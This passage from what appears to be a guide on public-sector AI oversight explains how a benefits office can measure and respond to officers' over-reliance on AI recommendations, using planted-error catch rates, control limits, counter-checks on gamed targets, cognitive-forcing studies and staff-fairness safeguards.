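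A chatbot often gives no single recommendation that a person could override, so the office has to look at the finished work. In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor classified each error in a set of news videos as major or minor and noted whether the AI or the journalist had introduced it. The AI had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones. A journalist had missed each of those 26 errors, so they resemble planted errors that a reviewer fails to catch. The counts don't include the AI errors that journalists removed, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

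The editor will miss some errors too. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), students who searched spreadsheets for errors found 54 of 97 (56%). Two such readers would together find about 81% if they missed errors independently. An office with one reader should treat its error count as a minimum.

Whoever reads the chats needs a definition of over-reliance to assess them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists signs of over-reliance for labelling AI incidents, including failing to question an output that proved wrong and letting the AI decide alone when the decision needed human judgement. It excludes cases where the AI made a mistake but the user did not over-rely on it.

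The reader should also look at how people checked the AI's answers. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student said that when stuck and short of time, they first asked a different AI model, but it "kept giving similar answers". A second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first, so the office should count a check only if the person went to a source, such as the payslip or the text of the rule.

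Finished work can look good even if its author doesn't understand it, which is why the table includes an unaided test. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who coded by hand, and they finished only slightly faster, according to PPC Land. People who relied heavily on AI to write or debug code averaged less than 40%, Anthropic reports. But these subgroups were small, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who were struggling may have delegated more.

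### A quarterly report

Suppose the 1,000 claims in the worked example are one team's judge-first claims for the spring. In the summer, the team handles another 1,000 with the same mix of right and wrong first judgements and AI recommendations. Raters also score a sample of reasons on the rubric, and a reason passes if it scores at least 2 out of 3.

| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
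| RAIR (switched to the AI's right answer) | 126 of 180 (70%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| RSR (kept their own right answer) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Catch rate | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Reasons for accepting that pass | 55 of 100 (55%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Reasons for overriding that pass | 78 of 100 (78%) | 30 of 38 (79%) |
| Right decisions | 894 | 902 |
| Right decisions by the AI alone | 900 | 900 |

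In the spring, the team made more wrong decisions by rejecting good advice (54) than by giving up right answers (32), so the office could start by telling officers how reliable the AI is on routine claims. The 70% catch rate is probably an overestimate, since officers corrected only 48% of the AI's real errors. Their reasons for accepting were weaker than their reasons for overriding. Some officers may have approved claims without much thought, or felt that agreement needed no explanation. The activity logs for the 45 failed reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

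The team made eight more right decisions in the summer, but officers corrected only 20 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 48. Accuracy still rose because they introduced only 18 errors of their own, down from 54. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the summer was better, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The summer was worse if an AI error that officers let through does more than about 1.3 times (36 ÷ 28) as much harm as an error they introduce.

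The officers became much more reluctant to override the AI, with the criterion *c* rising from 0.14 to 0.98. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by *d′*, fell from 0.78 to 0.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They still disagreed with the AI on 260 claims before seeing its answer. The office should therefore find out whether supervisors had begun to question overrides or caseloads had grown before paying for training in how to spot errors.

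The office should report these measures separately, with the counts, so that readers can see how few cases lie behind some of the percentages.

### How much a result can vary by chance

Catch rates go up and down even when officers' performance stays the same. Control limits show how large a change has to be before the office should look for a cause. A common choice is three standard errors either side of the usual rate *p*, for *n* planted errors:

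*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a usual catch rate of 70% and 40 planted errors a month, the limits are about 48% and 92%. Officers whose underlying catch rate stays at 70% would fall outside these limits in about three months in 1,000. With 200 planted errors a quarter, the limits narrow to about 60% and 80%.

The team's summer result of 45% is just below the lower limit for 40 errors, so the office should investigate. A result of 55% would have been within the limits, but it would not have proved that nothing was wrong. If the true catch rate fell to 55%, the result for a month with 40 planted errors would have only about a one in five chance of falling outside the limits. For a quarter with 200 planted errors, the chance would be more than nine in ten. Pooling three months of 40 errors each narrows the limits to about 57% and 83% and raises the chance to about two in three, without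 planting any more errors.

A long run of slightly low results is also a warning. If the true catch rate is still 70%, there is less than a 1 in 250 chance that eight monthly results in a row will all fall below 70%.

The limits assume that planted errors are equally hard to catch from month to month and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another. If the quality team plants more overlooked exceptions and fewer misread wages, the catch rate will fall even if officers are just as careful. When a result is outside the limits, the office should first check the planted claims. An unusually high result needs checking too, because officers may have learned to recognise these claims.

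### What happens when managers set targets

A manager's target for overrides can do the same damage as a legal minimum. Suppose managers demand 50 more overrides than in the spring, and officers pick them at random from the 898 recommendations they had accepted. About 47 of those 50 acceptances were right and three were wrong, so overriding them lowers accuracy from 89.4% to about 85%, while the override rate rises to 15.2% and meets the target.

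Other measures are just as easy to meet without deliberating:

| Target | How people can meet it | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Leave the file open | See whether the catch rate rises too |
| Higher rubric scores | Copy the AI's reason or reuse an old one | Change a fact in the case and ask for the new decision |
| More dissent in meetings | Agree beforehand who will object | Compare objections with private votes |
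| Higher catch rate | Reject anything unusual | Count false alarms |

Padded review times often cluster just above the minimum. If the minimum is 30 seconds, and 180 of 1,000 decisions take between 30 and 35 seconds but only ten take between 25 and 30, officers are probably waiting for the minimum to pass. The office can look for copied reasons by searching for the same sentence across different claims. Some repetition is legitimate because many claims depend on the same rule, but two files rarely contain the same payslip figure, so a repeated figure suggests copying. Staged dissent may be harder to spot in a small panel, where members could also coordinate their private votes. An objection that cites a fact nobody else had raised is useful even if the member agreed beforehand to make it.

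Managers can also distort the catch rate by asking for easier planted errors. Someone who is not accountable for the result should therefore choose the items and set their difficulty. The office could instead set targets for what managers control, such as keeping caseloads below a limit or completing re-reviews on time, and use officers' rates only to find problems.

### How reliance changes over time

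Spatola found that people can come to rely more over time on systems that give direct answers, and then notice fewer of the systems' errors. He gives no figures, so an office can't use his account to predict how quickly the change will happen. He recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure, which a single test at launch would not show.

A 12-week experiment with chess learners suggests that people may not correct the problem themselves. All the learners received AI tips at key moments, but some could also ask for help whenever they wanted, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Those who could ask improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. The learners who could ask knew they relied on the AI too much, yet used it more and more. Experienced officers differ from learners because they already have the skill, but the result is a reason not to depend on officers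 to limit their own use.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked alone. An office can easily miss such a loss if it tests people only with the AI switched on. An experiment described by MIT Media Lab avoided this by measuring people's performance with a chatbot and later without it. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it.

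#### When the AI changes

A new version of the AI can alter the results even if officers behave exactly as before. Harvard D3 warns that the performance of people and AI together may not rise in step with the AI's accuracy. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on the 1,000 claims from 90% to 95%, while the officers' first judgements stay 80% right and their mistakes remain unrelated to the AI's. With the same RAIR and RSR as in the spring:

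right decisions = 760 + 190 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.6 = 917

With the AI's help, the officers now get 917 decisions right, 23 more than before. But the AI alone would now get 950 right, so they get 33 fewer right than it would, compared with six fewer before. The officers need to know that the AI has improved, and to override it less often on the claims where it now does well.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as the AI's error rate falls, and that oversight is cheaper when people can predict which tasks the AI does badly. An update may make those predictions out of date. Officers who had learned to distrust the AI on self-employed claimants might keep checking those claims closely after its errors had shifted to other claims. The errors they miss could do real damage, since *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*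 (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) says that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

The office should test each new version on closed claims before release, tell officers what has changed, and calculate new control limits once it has enough results.

#### When the workload changes

Knowledge at Wharton argues that organisations treat each productivity gain as the new baseline and shorten deadlines, which pushes staff to rely on AI for more of their work. It gives no data for this, but an office can check the claim by plotting claims per officer beside the catch rate. The office should measure any time saved before raising caseloads, because staff may misjudge it. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

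If the catch rate falls after a busy quarter in which the AI also changed, the office needs to separate the causes. It can keep a fixed set of closed claims with the old version's recommendations and give officers part of it each quarter. Because the set is fixed, a falling score on it suggests that the officers have changed. If the score holds steady while the catch rate in ordinary work falls, workload or the new version is a more likely cause.

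### What to do about poor results

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting errors in AI output to test whether people catch them, and suggests that organisations use the results to choose a response, such as training. But training will do little to help officers who notice the error and are afraid to override the AI.

#### Making people think before they accept

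Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer, for instance by making them wait for it. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI suggested which one to replace and was right 75% of the time.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing, but was 49% among people with no AI. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), presumably because people also rejected more good advice. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the fall in over-reliance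 could have been due to chance.

The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. People tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose a design.

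The results for generative AI are weaker still. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a crucial step changed or failed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

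The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the control group, which had no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore gives an office little reason to add either prompt.

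Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the cases where it is likely to help. In the benefits office, these would be the unusual claims, where the AI is wrong 30% of the time. The AI is wrong on only 5% of routine claims, so using cognitive forcing there would mostly lead people to doubt correct recommendations.

#### Reasons, time and feedback

Requiring a one-sentence reason for every decision, whether or not officers agree with the AI, need not take more time than requiring long explanations of overrides alone. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 40 claims a day would take 20 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for the long explanations. The evidence that this improves decisions is indirect and mixed. Accountability reduced errors in one simulated flight task but did not significantly reduce them among professional pilots.

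When logs show that officers decide faster than they can read, the office could give them more time, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. Time pressure increased pathologists' reliance on AI but made no clear difference to how well people judged advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Increasing the time per claim from 10 to 12 minutes takes a fifth more staff time, so the office should first try it in randomly chosen weeks and see whether the catch rate rises.

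The evidence for feedback on past decisions is also mixed. Feedback helped in the same puzzles when combined with payment for right answers. But in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants learned the right answer after every statement and still hardly became more accurate with practice. The benefits office could send officers a monthly selection of re-reviewed claims, with as many acceptances as overrides, because officers who heard only about their mistaken overrides might learn that agreeing is safer.

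### When human review adds nothing

If none of these responses works, the office should consider ending human review for some claims. The fact-checking experiment shows how the office could choose which ones.

Agarwal and colleagues had people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true, and people could search the web. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was close to 0% or 100%, they would have done better by following it. When it was 50%, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time.

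This suggested letting the AI decide when it was confident and leaving the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on new participants:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% |

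Dividing the work was more accurate than having people decide everything with AI help, and it cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added almost nothing. People gave the AI's information roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own information.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, and their wrong answers about Wikipedia harmed nobody. The method also requires an AI whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities using statements whose answers they knew, and an office would need to adjust its own AI's probabilities using re-reviewed claims.

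In the benefits office, the AI is right on 760 of the 800 routine claims, and officers' first judgements are right on 160 of the 200 unusual ones. If the AI decided the routine claims and officers decided the unusual ones without its advice, the office would get 920 of the 1,000 claims right, up from 894, and officers would review only a fifth as many. But nobody would correct the AI's 40 errors on routine claims. Officers now correct about 19 of them, if they resist bad advice equally often on both kinds of claim. If leaving those 19 errors uncorrected would make families lose their homes, the office might reasonably keep reviewing routine claims.

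The office should also allow for chance before it concludes that review adds nothing. Officers made 48 correct overrides and 54 incorrect ones, so the 95% interval for the overrides' effect on accuracy runs from 2.6 percentage points worse to 1.4 points better. The office should then test the new division of work on new claims, because a rule usually performs best on the data it was based on.

The office still needs people to check a random sample of the claims it automates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the American food-benefit programme with reviewers who either checked only the cases the AI had flagged or combined this with ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target with AI flags alone and 25 with the combination. Even when it flagged all of these errors, a gap remained (21 against 27),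 because the AI couldn't detect some types of error.

Accuracy is only one reason for human review. The office might automate routine awards but keep an officer for every refusal, so that someone can consider hardship and answer to the family. Automating refusals could also bring extra legal duties.

### Fairness to staff

Chance makes these measures unreliable for ranking individuals, as it does with overrides, even though they produce detailed records of how each person works. Suppose 20 officers each see 24 planted errors a year, and all have a true catch rate of 70%. The lowest scorer would probably catch a little over half and the highest nearly nine in ten. Officers who handle more unusual claims would also look worse for reasons outside their control.

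The office should therefore report by team and keep individual rates out of appraisals. It should combine small teams into groups of, say, at least five people before reporting, because in a team of two or three everyone can work out whose results they are. Team averages can hide one officer who approves everything unread. The quality team could raise such a case privately with the officer, starting by asking about her caseload and whether she worked from paper files. If the office suspects misconduct, it should investigate separately and let her respond to the evidence.

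Monitoring also affects how willing people are to use the office's AI. An officer who thinks her manager reads her chats may stop asking the office's chatbot basic questions and use one on her own phone, where the office can't see the conversation or protect the claimant's details. Reviewers should see chats without names, and the office should tell staff which records it keeps, who can see them and when it deletes them. It doesn't need to record keystrokes or webcam images, since none of the measures uses them.

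Officers should be able to see their own results and correct errors in the record. The quarterly report should also cover their managers, including the caseloads managers set and how often they question overrides compared with acceptances.
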